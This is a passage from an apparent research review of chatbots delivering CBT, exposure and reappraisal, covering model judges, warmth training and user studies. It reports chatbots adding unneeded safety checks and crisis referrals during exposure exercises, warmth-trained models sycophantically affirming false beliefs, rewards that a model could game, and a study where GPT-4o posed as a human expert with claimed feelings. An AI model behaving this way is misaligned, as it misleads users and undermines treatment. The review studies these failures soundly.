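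All four did well, with overall scores between 0.93 and 0.96. The researchers then added a more alarming statement to the start of each of 29 exercises on everyday matters such as housework and sleep, for example that the client had been having thoughts of hurting themselves. The safety score in the table is higher when a model leaves out safety content the judges considered unnecessary.

| Model | Overall, original exercises | Overall, alarming versions | Completeness, alarming versions | Safety score, alarming versions |
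|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Contrary to what BN and colleagues say, these results don't replicate the exposure results, and the models don't rank in the same order. Sonnet came first in the exposure test but here fell behind Qwen and Gemini, which went from zero fidelity at the highest exposure level to almost perfect scores.

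The stated instructions could explain much of that improvement, because they ruled out some of the behaviour that had lost Qwen and Gemini points. The tasks also differed, since challenging a thought is a common and well-defined writing task, while an exposure therapist often has to say almost nothing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to rerun the exposure turns with equally clear instructions.

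### When stopping the exercise is right

In the alarming CBT exercises, Sonnet typically acknowledged the thoughts of self-harm, did the exercise, and ended by asking about the client's safety. The judges flagged these questions 31% of the time. BN and colleagues argue that in a real session, such a question would suggest that the therapist cares more about liability than about the work.

That seems wrong when a client has just mentioned thoughts of hurting themselves. Scholich and colleagues' therapists would have asked about the danger directly. Sonnet's safety check also did not clearly break its instructions, which restricted crisis resources but not questions about safety. The judges never flagged a safety check, crisis resource or refusal in Qwen's or Gemini's replies to these exercises. The paper calls these two models "robust", but a supervisor might worry about a trainee who kept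 discussing housework after a client mentioned self-harm.

The exposure scores have a similar problem. If a patient who is recounting a memory says they plan to kill themselves tonight, the therapist should stop the recounting and deal with the danger. A model could score zero on protocol fidelity for doing so, even though it made the right decision.

Whether that happened depends on the six turns labelled as imminent risk. The paper prints only one of them, the hostage memory, in which the patient describes a quiet room, a sniffling boy and the sound of sirens. Nothing in it suggests suicide or self-harm, so it does not fit the label. GPT-5.4 seems to have made much the same mistake in labelling this turn as Gemini made in answering it. Staying with the exercise was right here, and Gemini's low fidelity score was fair. But if the patient really was suicidal in any of the other turns, a low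 score there could be a good sign, so a developer can learn very little from an average across both kinds of turn.

The three model judges disagreed about the level of risk in 70.8% of cases, so adding more judges would be unlikely to make it easy to tell a remembered danger from a present one. A chatbot in use would have the same difficulty. A therapist knows that the exercise has begun, can see the patient and can stay until they are calmer. A chatbot that receives "I'm facing oncoming traffic" with no context has good reason to ask whether the person is in danger, because interrupting the exercise by mistake does much less harm than ignoring a real emergency.

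### Whether safety training is the cause

The paper attributes the problem to safety training, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give replies that people rate highly. This is plausible, because people probably prefer replies that reassure them and point to help, and a model that learned to give such replies might also give them during exposure.

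But the study does not isolate the cause, because it compared four finished models from different companies, which differ in size, training text and much else. The researchers could have isolated it by comparing the same model before and after safety training, or by training two copies that differed only in their safety training. Sonnet brought up crisis lines in only 2 flagged cases, which the researchers attribute to better-calibrated training. If they are right, safety training can also teach a model when to hold back, and the problem is how developers do that training.

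Other causes could produce the same replies. Grounding is common advice for people having flashbacks, so the models may have learned it from ordinary text before any safety training. They may also have had no information that this patient was in exposure therapy.

The evidence is weaker still for GPT-OSS-20B, which left some of the alarming CBT exercises unfinished. BN and colleagues interpret this as avoidance of distressing content. But some replies broke off mid-sentence, and the model had already left 8% of the original exercises incomplete, so a technical limit or general unreliability could also explain the unfinished exercises. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title. They show that warm, cautious replies can spoil an exposure exercise, but not what led the models to write them.

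### How warmth can raise the score for the work

The judges agreed much more about warmth than about how well the chatbots did their task. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.872 for acknowledgement and 0.607 for protocol fidelity, but only 0.272 for therapeutic appropriateness. Agreement on false reassurance, which is central to the paper's argument, was at chance level (−0.001). BN and colleagues accept that this last measure needs more work.

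Opus gave an average appropriateness score of 0.52, and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. Of about 1,000 replies, Opus rejected 396 that GPT-5.4 approved. The researchers read these replies and found that Opus's scores reflected the exposure exercise, while GPT-5.4 had scored the replies as if they belonged to an ordinary supportive conversation.

GPT-5.4's scores look like an example of the halo effect that Young and Beck saw in people who rate therapists. Qwen's reply to the car accident, for example, opens with a remark on how terrifying the moment must feel. A judge that has given the reply full marks for acknowledgement may treat the breathing exercise as further kindness and mark it as appropriate, though it might have failed the same exercise in a flat tone.

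Two judges could also differ only because one is stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 school essays on a 1,000-point scale. The models' correlations with human scores were similar (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. In the exposure test, Opus was stricter than GPT-5.4 across all the qualities, averaging 0.67 to GPT-5.4's 0.86. But the gap between them was twice as wide on appropriateness, so general strictness probably isn't the whole explanation.

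GPT-5.4 may also have applied the wrong standard. A judge scoring replies as if the patient wanted ordinary support would approve of grounding even in a cold reply, without a halo effect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could change only the warmth of a reply, keep its steps the same, and see whether the score for the work changes. BN and colleagues did not try this, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which changes features such as emotional tone while preserving the quality of an answer.

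Their judges seem to have scored all six qualities in one pass, which encourages halo. In Sunkavalli's study, asking for each score separately roughly halved the halo, measured as how much an essay's sub-scores still moved together after accounting for its overall quality. Model judges did not clearly show more halo than trained human raters, so replacing them with people would not by itself solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate scoring and traces research on halo in human ratings back to 1920.

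Narrower questions may help too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) suggests that an earlier mental health study found little agreement between model judges and people because its criteria were too broad and its scale had ten points. BN and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their judges agreed more about whether a reply suited the current phase than about whether it was appropriate overall, and more still (0.704) on the CBT exercises, which had definite parts to check.

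### Where model judges and experts part

No clinician scored the replies in BN and colleagues' study, so it can't show which judge was right. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues had four model judges and three experts with psychiatric training rate ten replies to each of 1,000 mental health messages. The model judges scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale. Their scores for how informative the replies were came closer to the experts', differing by −0.14 to 0.46 points. In Zhan and colleagues' earlier study, GPT-4 also gave unguided replies generous scores.

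The judges were better at ranking models. When Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the messages, judges and experts ranked the models fairly similarly for empathy, although the estimate of their agreement was imprecise because there were only nine models. They agreed much less about which models were safer. A developer might therefore use such a judge to choose the more empathetic of two models, but not to decide whether either is good enough for patients.

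Agreement can also depend on the judge's instructions. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tested five prompts for a GPT-4o judge on replies to counselling questions. The best prompt had an agreement of 0.764 with human empathy ratings, where 1 is perfect. The researchers chose it because it matched those same ratings best, so it might do less well on new ones.

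Whole conversations seem harder to judge. In *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models played both counsellor and client in motivational interviewing, the counselling method that draws out a client's own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 of these conversations on six qualities, and GPT-5 Nano rated them on the same scales.

The model's scores correlated modestly with the experts' for depth (0.33) and for progress through the client's problem (0.36). The correlations for empathy and adherence to the method were close to zero. A second judge, GLM-5, did little better, with correlations of 0.03 for empathy and 0.17 for adherence.

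The result for empathy may be weak evidence of how well the model judges rate. The experts gave conversations by two of the six models average scores of 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5, and the model judges' scores were also very high. When nearly every conversation scores close to 5, even two excellent raters will show a low correlation. The result for adherence is more worrying. The experts' scores varied more and the two experts agreed well with each other (0.79), so they could evidently recognise good motivational interviewing when the model judge could not.

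In the same study, Meng and colleagues measured adherence by having software count each counsellor's moves and compare them with a recommended mix of 50% reflections, 25% questions, 20% information or advice, and 5% other moves. The two models with the highest empathy ratings from experts, LLaMA and Phi, had the worst match, at 53%, while the other four scored at least 80%. LLaMA and Phi asked more questions than recommended, but more than 90% of their questions were open, which the experts may have taken as a sign of interest in the client. This suggests that a counsellor can score lower on adherence for asking questions that make the conversation feel more empathetic, but the evidence is weak because the study covered only six models and their empathy ratings differed little.

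Model judges can also give high scores to counsellors that avoid difficult work. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) tested 19 counsellor models with simulated clients who resisted the counselling. A model judge gave general-purpose models the highest scores on most measures, but the researchers concluded that these models had earned them by avoiding the resistance. A developer who chose a model by those scores could end up with one that drifts from the treatment whenever a client objects.

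### Warmth that does not fit the moment

*MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked people how a chatbot's warmth felt as a conversation went on. It found that the warmth could seem both too shallow and too strong, whereas empathy scores usually treat more warmth as better. The 82 participants, all young adults in Korea, and the chatbot, GPT-4o, answered 33 increasingly personal questions over three stages of about 15 minutes. The participants were not patients, and the chatbot had no treatment to deliver.

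In the first study, with 29 people, the chatbot responded in its usual way. Participants complained that it picked out keywords and gave generic sympathy. One person said they had felt depressed when they had to stay at home during the pandemic, and that the time off afterwards had been hard too. The chatbot replied that it sounded as if they had been through a lot and that it was glad they were enjoying their club activities, then asked whether to go on to the next question. A rater who saw only the acknowledgement might credit it with empathy.

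In the second study, with 53 new people, the chatbot criticised and rewrote each reply before sending it. It was instructed to use more natural language and to show empathy only where the user's concern suited its assigned personality. After the first stage, participants felt closer to it than those in the first study had (2.87 against 2.26 out of 7), but this advantage had disappeared by the third stage. Some found it insincere or overwhelmingly positive. Among people whose chatbot had a personality like their own, 10 of 16 complained of this, compared with 1 of 13 in the first study.

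The rewritten replies also contained 72% more expressions of agreement. The increase was 98% when the chatbot's personality matched the user's and 25% when it was the opposite. Asking the chatbot for empathy where it and the user were alike may have given it more occasions to agree, but the researchers changed several instructions at once and can't tell which one mattered. People also weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other.

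Hong and colleagues then used an established measure of empathy to score English translations of the second study's conversations. The scores did not reliably separate the 20 people who had described the empathy as hollow, excessive or unconditional from 9 who had found it fitting. With so few people, a real difference could have gone unnoticed, and translation may have removed some of the tone. But the measure scores one reply at a time, and some of these complaints were about hearing the same encouragement repeatedly.

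## Experiments that train models for warmth or for protocol

Training experiments can help test whether warmth makes a model skip an exercise, which comparing finished chatbots can't show because they also differ in other ways. Researchers train a copy of a model to be warmer or to follow a treatment more closely, then give the original and the copy the same tests. If training for one quality also changes the other, something in the training caused the change. Because any retraining can alter a model in unintended ways, researchers need another copy that has had similar training without the push towards warmth or protocol to find out what caused it.

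### Five models that learned to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to reply more warmly. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound warmer while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. The models then learned to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The researchers tested each model after two passes through the examples, when its warmth had almost stopped rising.

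The tests used questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. With that rise, a model that got 10% of its answers wrong would get about 17% wrong, or roughly 75% more mistakes. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, but all four task averages are lower, so that range presumably describes the worst combinations of model and test. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), changes the range to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase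 rather than a rise in percentage points.

In one example from the release, a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and said they thought he had. The original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version called the question an intriguing piece of history, said that many people believe he escaped, and added that declassified documents support the idea.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this kind of sycophancy by adding a sentence to the question that stated a wrong answer as the user's belief. They also added sentences about the user's feelings or attitude towards the chatbot. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

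| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.87 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened by 60% when users expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no reliable difference. Both sets of models made more errors when users stated false beliefs, and the increase was larger for the warm models.

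### Whether warmth caused the errors

The warm models wrote shorter replies, which tend to contain more errors, but controlling for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points. The training did not broadly damage the models either. They did about as well in mathematics as before and refused harmful requests about as often, although Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on a test of general knowledge.

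For the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models to be cold, using the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and test condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. Asking the same three models for warmth in their standing instructions also tended to lower accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with training. The largest drop was 14 points, in Qwen 32B when the user stated a false belief.

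A cold model is an imperfect control, though, because learning to be direct may improve accuracy and so hide damage from the retraining itself. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* therefore adds a plain version of each model, trained on the original replies with no change of tone. Its researchers trained three models of about eight billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. The plain versions often lost at least as much accuracy as the warm ones. On the four question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, the warm version of a model did better than the plain one in seven of 12 comparisons, worse in four and the same in one. The researchers attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

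This is a serious objection for small models, but it's less convincing for the larger ones, since Ibrahim and colleagues' cold versions learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and lost little or no accuracy. The newer study also used multiple-choice questions for medicine and misconceptions, which don't allow an evasive answer like the one about Hitler. And it could hardly have detected a rise in sycophancy, because the untrained models already sided with the user in about 94 to 96% of its test cases.

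A second experiment in the same paper gives some support to the original worry. This time the training examples resembled the tests. One version of each model learned to use a warm tone for everything, and another learned to match its tone to the task, such as direct for mathematics, firm for correcting users and warm for emotional support. One test checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when pressed in a prompt to promote a falsehood. Uniform warmth lowered the honesty score on this test in all three models, for example from 0.50 to 0.27 in Llama. The versions with varied tones scored higher than the warm ones every time. The experiment had no plain version, so the size of warmth's own effect is unclear.

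### From false facts to harsh self-judgements

The two studies measured accuracy, honesty and agreement with false beliefs, not how well models carried out an intervention, so applying the results to task adherence takes an inference. Reappraisal and CBT often require a chatbot to question a user's beliefs, often while the user is sad. Warm models made many more errors than the original models when users were sad or stated a false belief. A chatbot trained for warmth might therefore also fail to question a belief such as "it was all my fault". Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that their warm models also affirmed users more often in personal advice scenarios where they should not have.

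The inference is weak for users who blame themselves. Agreeing with a user that Hitler escaped pleases them, but agreeing that they ruined a product launch would hurt them, so a warm model might be more likely to say it wasn't their fault. A sycophancy test would score that reply well because it contradicts the user, but the reply leaves out the reappraisal just as agreement would.

The models also had no standing instruction to question anyone's beliefs. Such an instruction might counteract the training, since the four models in BN and colleagues' study did the original CBT exercises well when their prompts told them to. The warm models also kept their skill at mathematics, so they might still be able to follow the steps of a treatment.

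All five models are also old. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight more recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by changing their instructions rather than retraining them. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Seven of the eight failed to validate feelings in at most 5.5% of the conversations designed to test this. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed to validate feelings more often. In a smaller test, even an accuracy instruction that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect in two of four models. Current models therefore show some of the same tension between warmth and accuracy when operators push for accuracy, though better wording may avoid it.

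### Training for acceptance and commitment therapy

Other researchers have trained models to deliver a treatment and measured how their empathy changed. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy. This form of CBT tries to change how people relate to painful thoughts rather than get rid of them.

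A larger model, Mistral Large, wrote both sides of 100 therapy sessions. Tahir scored the sessions for fidelity to the treatment and for empathy, and kept the 50 with the best combined scores as training examples. Some copies of the small model learned to imitate the therapist's replies. Others learned through ORPO, a method that makes a preferred reply more likely and a less preferred alternative less likely. Half of the copies also wrote out their reasoning before each reply.

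Six versions, including the untrained model with and without written reasoning, each held 150 sessions with patients played by GPT-5 mini. A copy of Mistral Large fine-tuned on human ratings scored every transcript for both qualities. Fidelity means consistency with the treatment's principles.

| Version of the model | Fidelity | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.26 | 5.45 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 26.87 | 5.29 |
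| Imitation | 22.12 | 4.72 |
| Imitation, with reasoning | 24.79 | 5.07 |
| ORPO | 29.48 | 5.76 |
| ORPO, with reasoning | 29.56 | 5.68 |

Training with ORPO raised the empathy and fidelity scores, while training by imitation lowered them. Tahir suspects that imitation taught the model the surface features of the examples, while ORPO taught it an approach to the work. Across the sessions, empathy had correlations of .84 to .87 with three parts of the fidelity scale, and Tahir concludes that empathy and fidelity reinforce each other.

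The correlations are probably too high, as Tahir partly acknowledges, because one judge scored both qualities from the same transcript, so the score for one could influence the score for the other. Some of the therapist behaviour that the treatment calls for may also sound empathic. Correlations this strong suggest that the two scores largely measured the same thing.

Tahir selected the training examples for empathy as well as fidelity to the treatment, so the model had warm sessions to learn from. Tahir does not explain where ORPO's less preferred replies came from. If they were colder as well as less faithful, the method rewarded empathy directly. The experiment shows that a small model can improve at both empathy and fidelity when its training favours both, at least according to one judge.

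### Reinforcement learning with a CBT scale

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used both clinicians and a model judge to check its results. Conversations were scored on the CTRS, the scale for rating CBT sessions, and on four yes-or-no safety questions: whether the chatbot gave advice about medication, and whether it failed to deal with a crisis, abuse, or a patient's inability to function in daily life.

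The researchers first checked their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against two CBT practitioners from the team, who rated 116 short conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. The judge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with theirs. On safety, the judge was good at catching problems but raised many false alarms. It caught 21 of the 26 failures to deal with a crisis, for example, but also flagged 31 conversations in which the practitioners saw no such failure.

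The team then ran the judge on 133 sessions led by human clinicians, which other people had already labelled as high or low quality. The good sessions averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the poor ones 0.13. The results show that the judge can distinguish good sessions from bad ones, but they are weaker evidence that it can distinguish one skill from another, because the good sessions scored higher on all 11 items, which a halo effect could also produce.

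For training, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and gets a numerical reward. Qwen3 4B, another small model, held four conversations with each simulated patient. The judge scored all four, and the training made replies like those in the better conversations more likely. Over the whole run, the judge scored 17,920 conversations. The reward for each was

reward = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₉) / 6 − 0.1 × *v*

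where *s*₁ to *s*₉ are the scores on nine CTRS items, each from 0 to 6, and *v* is the number of safety problems. The team left out guided discovery and the application of techniques, because the practitioners had agreed too little about them. One safety problem cost the model as much as losing 0.6 of a point on a single item.

The two practitioners rated 20 conversations from before the training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. The table gives their scores and the judge's on a scale from 0 to 1.

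| | Practitioners, before | Practitioners, after | Judge, before | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Focus on key thoughts and behaviours | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Strategy for change | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
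| **Average of all nine items** | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| **Rate of safety problems** | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Before training, the model mostly offered general validation. Afterwards, it identified automatic thoughts, reflected the beliefs behind them and agreed on next steps with the patient. An average of 0.57 across the whole scale would be about 38 out of 66 points, just short of the 40 that CBT trials usually require.

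The two items closest to empathy, understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, both rose a lot, but both were also part of the reward. A model can therefore become warmer while it learns the protocol, but this result doesn't show that learning the protocol makes it warmer. When the smaller Qwen3 1.7B went through the same training, its average score from the judge rose from 0.09 to 0.29. Its interpersonal effectiveness stayed almost the same (0.43 before and 0.42 after), so following the protocol more closely did not make it noticeably colder.

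The team also checked whether training had improved the model's responses or only its scores from the judge used in training. Two other model judges also preferred the trained version, as did an outside clinician who rated 20 sessions without knowing which model had produced them. Adding CBT jargon to old conversations did not raise the judge's scores. The score for guided discovery, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.11 to 0.75 in a separate comparison, but the practitioners disagreed about that item, so the figure is hard to trust. All of the patients were simulated, and each conversation had only ten messages.

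That comparison also tested other ways of improving the same model. Training it to imitate human CBT therapists lowered its average on the nine items from 0.23 to 0.15 and its interpersonal effectiveness from 0.61 to 0.32. Imitation had also made performance worse in Tahir's study. Rewriting the prompt automatically, without retraining the model, raised the average to 0.49 and interpersonal effectiveness to 0.81, compared with 0.59 and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. An operator could therefore get nearly three quarters of the improvement in the average from a better prompt alone.

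### What happens to qualities the reward leaves out

Huang and colleagues also repeated the training without the safety penalty. The model still became much better at CBT, with an average judge score of 0.53. But its rate of safety problems was 0.43, slightly higher than before any training, and it failed to deal with a crisis in 70% of cases, compared with 10% with the penalty. The model could evidently score well on the CTRS without detecting that a patient was in danger.

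Something similar may happen when the reward depends only on the user's feelings. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model using a simulated user's emotion score at the end of each conversation as the reward. The model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, and it largely kept its ability in mathematics and coding. Its style moved from offering solutions towards empathy. In Rimé's terms, this training rewards relief, and a model can score well without helping anyone see their situation differently. The researchers didn't give the model a treatment to deliver, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have kept to one.

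*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* includes a small experiment that trained a model with a reward based mainly on empathy. The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores for trivia and honesty each fell by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of its other abilities hardly changed. This was a single run with one model, but it suggests that the losses from rewarding empathy can be fairly small and confined to a few abilities.

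Rewarding a model for two qualities can protect both, though sometimes with some loss. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a model and had a language model playing 50 different patients judge their replies in pairs. The version trained only for empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety. A version trained for both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. Safety is not the same as adherence, and win rates depend on which models are compared. Training only for empathy did not make the model less safe, since that version still did better on safety than the untrained model, but the safest versions were not the most empathetic.

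*When Clients Stop Following* describes a reward for training a counselling model. The model gains points when the simulated client's mood improves and when the session moves to its next stage, and loses points for straying from the current stage. A separate program checks the change in mood so the model can't earn points just by exploiting the simulated client's own reports.

Together, these experiments suggest that the trade-off depends mostly on what the training rewards. Huang and colleagues' model improved greatly at both warmth and technique, which it could not have done if the two were inherently opposed. In motivational interviewing, empathic reflection is itself the technique, so it would be hard to train for one without the other. However, the models that improved at both were small and started out poor at CBT, so they had plenty of room to improve. A model already good at both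 may face a sharper trade-off, as Beikzadeh and colleagues' versions did between empathy and safety.

None of these studies trained a model for one quality alone and then measured the other. Huang and colleagues could come close by removing understanding and interpersonal effectiveness from their reward and asking clinicians whether the trained model seemed colder. To test the effect of warmth training on adherence, researchers could give Ibrahim and colleagues' warm, cold and original models the same CBT exercise and count how often each completes it.

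## User studies and clinical trials

To find out whether a chatbot's replies comfort people or change how they think, researchers have to ask the people who received them. Preferably, they also measure how those people are doing some time later, because people don't always notice what helped them recover, as Nils and Rimé found with human listeners.

### Reappraisal for anger, with and without validation

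In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih tested whether validation makes a chatbot's reappraisal work better. They asked full-time employees in the United States to describe a recent incident at work that made them angry. Each person then exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o and could continue afterwards.

The researchers instructed the model to help every participant rethink the incident (reappraisal), for example by considering that an annoying colleague might have personal problems. In two of the four conditions, the model also had to identify the person's emotion in each message, validate it and claim to share it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to a human expert named Emily Carter, who had a fake LinkedIn profile. To make the conversations seem natural, they had the model take 30 to 50 seconds to answer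 and make a typo in one out of five replies.

The table gives the results for the 1,208 people who remained after exclusions.

| Label and type of reply | People | Perceived success in regulating anger (1–7) | Fall in anger (points on a 1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, reappraisal only | 283 | 3.44 | 0.92 |
| AI, reappraisal and validation | 302 | 3.82 | 1.18 |
| Human, reappraisal only | 316 | 4.03 | 1.24 |
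| Human, reappraisal and validation | 307 | 4.30 | 1.49 |

Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, validation raised perceived success by almost 0.4 points and reduced anger by a further 0.26 points. Both effects are small (about a fifth of a standard deviation) but statistically reliable. Validation did not reliably affect other negative feelings or people's wish to continue the conversation.

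This is fairly good evidence for combining validation with reappraisal. Every reply had a 300-character limit, so the validating chatbot had to fit both into the same space. If validation had displaced useful reappraisal, anger should have fallen less, but it fell more. However, Li and Shih don't report ratings of the transcripts, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot did as much reappraisal when it also had to validate.

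They also conclude that validation narrowed the gap between AI and human partners, because the validating AI did about as well as the "human" who only reappraised. But in that comparison, only the AI validated. When both partners validated, the "human" still reduced anger by 0.31 points more than the AI, almost the same as the 0.32-point difference when neither did. Validation seems to have helped about equally under either label without removing the effect of the label. The researchers had also excluded 87 people who didn't believe that Emily Carter was human, which may have made her results look better but doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups with the AI label.

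### Why the validation helped

Li and Shih looked for an explanation using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through something else the treatment changes, such as how supported people feel. They tested five possible explanations separately for the two groups with the AI label.

| Possible explanation | Share of the effect on perceived success | Share of the effect on anger |
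|---|---|---|
| Feeling supported | 136% | 66% |
| Perceived empathy | 124% | 57% |
| Perceived expertise | 78% | 35% |
| Attachment to the partner | 77% | 28% |
| Perceived objectivity | Not reliable | Not reliable |

The shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. A share above 100% means validation's remaining effect was slightly negative once the analysis accounted for feeling supported or understood. Neither negative effect was distinguishable from zero.

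The analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment because Li and Shih randomly assigned validation, but not whether people felt understood. Participants also rated their anger and their partner in the same survey after the conversation, so someone who had calmed down for another reason may have credited the chatbot's empathy.

Validation made the chatbot seem more expert, even though claiming to share someone's anger shows no additional knowledge of how to manage it. This suggests that a good general impression of the chatbot contributed to its expertise ratings. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that displayed their "thinking", distinguished warmth from competence more clearly. They saw emotionally supportive thinking as warm and caring, and expertise-focused thinking as trustworthy and competent.

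Perceived success measures people's opinion of how well the conversation worked, not whether they recovered. The anger rating is more useful, but it came from a single question asked right after the conversation, when Rimé would expect comfort to have its greatest effect. Without a follow-up, the experiment can't show whether people were still less angry the next day or had only enjoyed some sympathy.

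The validation also went beyond telling people that their feelings made sense. The example sentences in the model's instructions included claims to feel hurt, proud or concerned, and to remember having felt the same way. Iftikhar and colleagues would call this deceptive empathy. The experiment doesn't show whether validation without these claims would have worked as well. Only 62% of people in the validating groups recognised that their partner had validated them, so a clearer difference in tone might have had a larger effect.

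### A fixed script for workplace stress

In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) had users do the reappraisal themselves. Their chatbot, also built on GPT-4o, guided 100 employees of a large US technology company through reappraising a stressful work situation in a single session.

The researchers scripted 11 questions in a fixed order. The first seven help the user identify what triggered the stress, what they thought and felt, and what they did as a result. The eighth is whether the trigger justifies such strong thoughts and feelings. The last three cover how the user could treat the trigger as a challenge, what new perspectives they could adopt, and how these might change their future reactions.

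The model decided how to acknowledge each answer and when to ask for more detail. Before sending a message, it had to check that the message matched the theme of the current question and revise it if it didn't. It was instructed not to offer advice or ready-made reinterpretations.

Users' average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, and they came to see stress as somewhat less harmful. But the study had no control group, and writing about the problem for 23 minutes, the average session length, might have helped by itself. The researchers also had no data from anyone who quit partway through.

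The researchers also used software to measure the emotional tone of users' messages, which became more positive towards the end. The script could explain much of that change, because the question about the user's most troubling thought comes near the beginning and the one about opportunities comes near the end. People who answer these questions will tend to sound more positive even if they feel no better.

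In the comments, many users said they valued the fixed order because it organised their thoughts, and one compared it to journaling with more structure. Another user was anxious about presenting to customers in a language that wasn't their own, and by the end had a plan to use automatic captions and pause for questions.

Other users found the same structure irritating. They complained that the chatbot asked about things they had already explained, or that the session was too long for a simple problem. Some wanted more questions so they could describe a complicated problem. One user objected that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable when the other team had already shown they were not. Following the script closely could make that fault worse, because the later questions encourage users to see the problem as an opportunity before anyone has established that it is one.

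Users also disagreed about the chatbot's empathy. Several appreciated the validation, but one wrote, "Lots of validation. It might have been better if it had challenged me." Another called the chatbot's imitation of empathy annoying, while a third found a message kind despite knowing it was automated. An average rating of the chatbot's warmth would not show this disagreement.

### Professionals read users' conversations

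Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, gave the model more freedom. Cognitive restructuring is the part of CBT in which a person tests an unhelpful thought and replaces it with a more accurate one. Five mental health professionals helped design the instructions and ten example conversations for CRBot, which ran on GPT-4. Unlike the stress chatbot, CRBot sometimes supplied evidence against a thought or suggested a new thought.

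Nineteen people aged 18 to 23, none with severe symptoms, had 95 conversations with CRBot about their own problems. Four other professionals then read samples of the transcripts. All four thought CRBot followed the main steps of cognitive restructuring and was good at validating users. They also praised its open questions, which helped users examine their thoughts.

Many of their criticisms concerned warmth that didn't fit what the user had said. CRBot told one user "That's a great example" when they had hardly given one. It seemed to offer the most praise when users were least engaged. One professional worried that people told they were "great" would work to earn the same praise again, or feel they had failed if they didn't get it.

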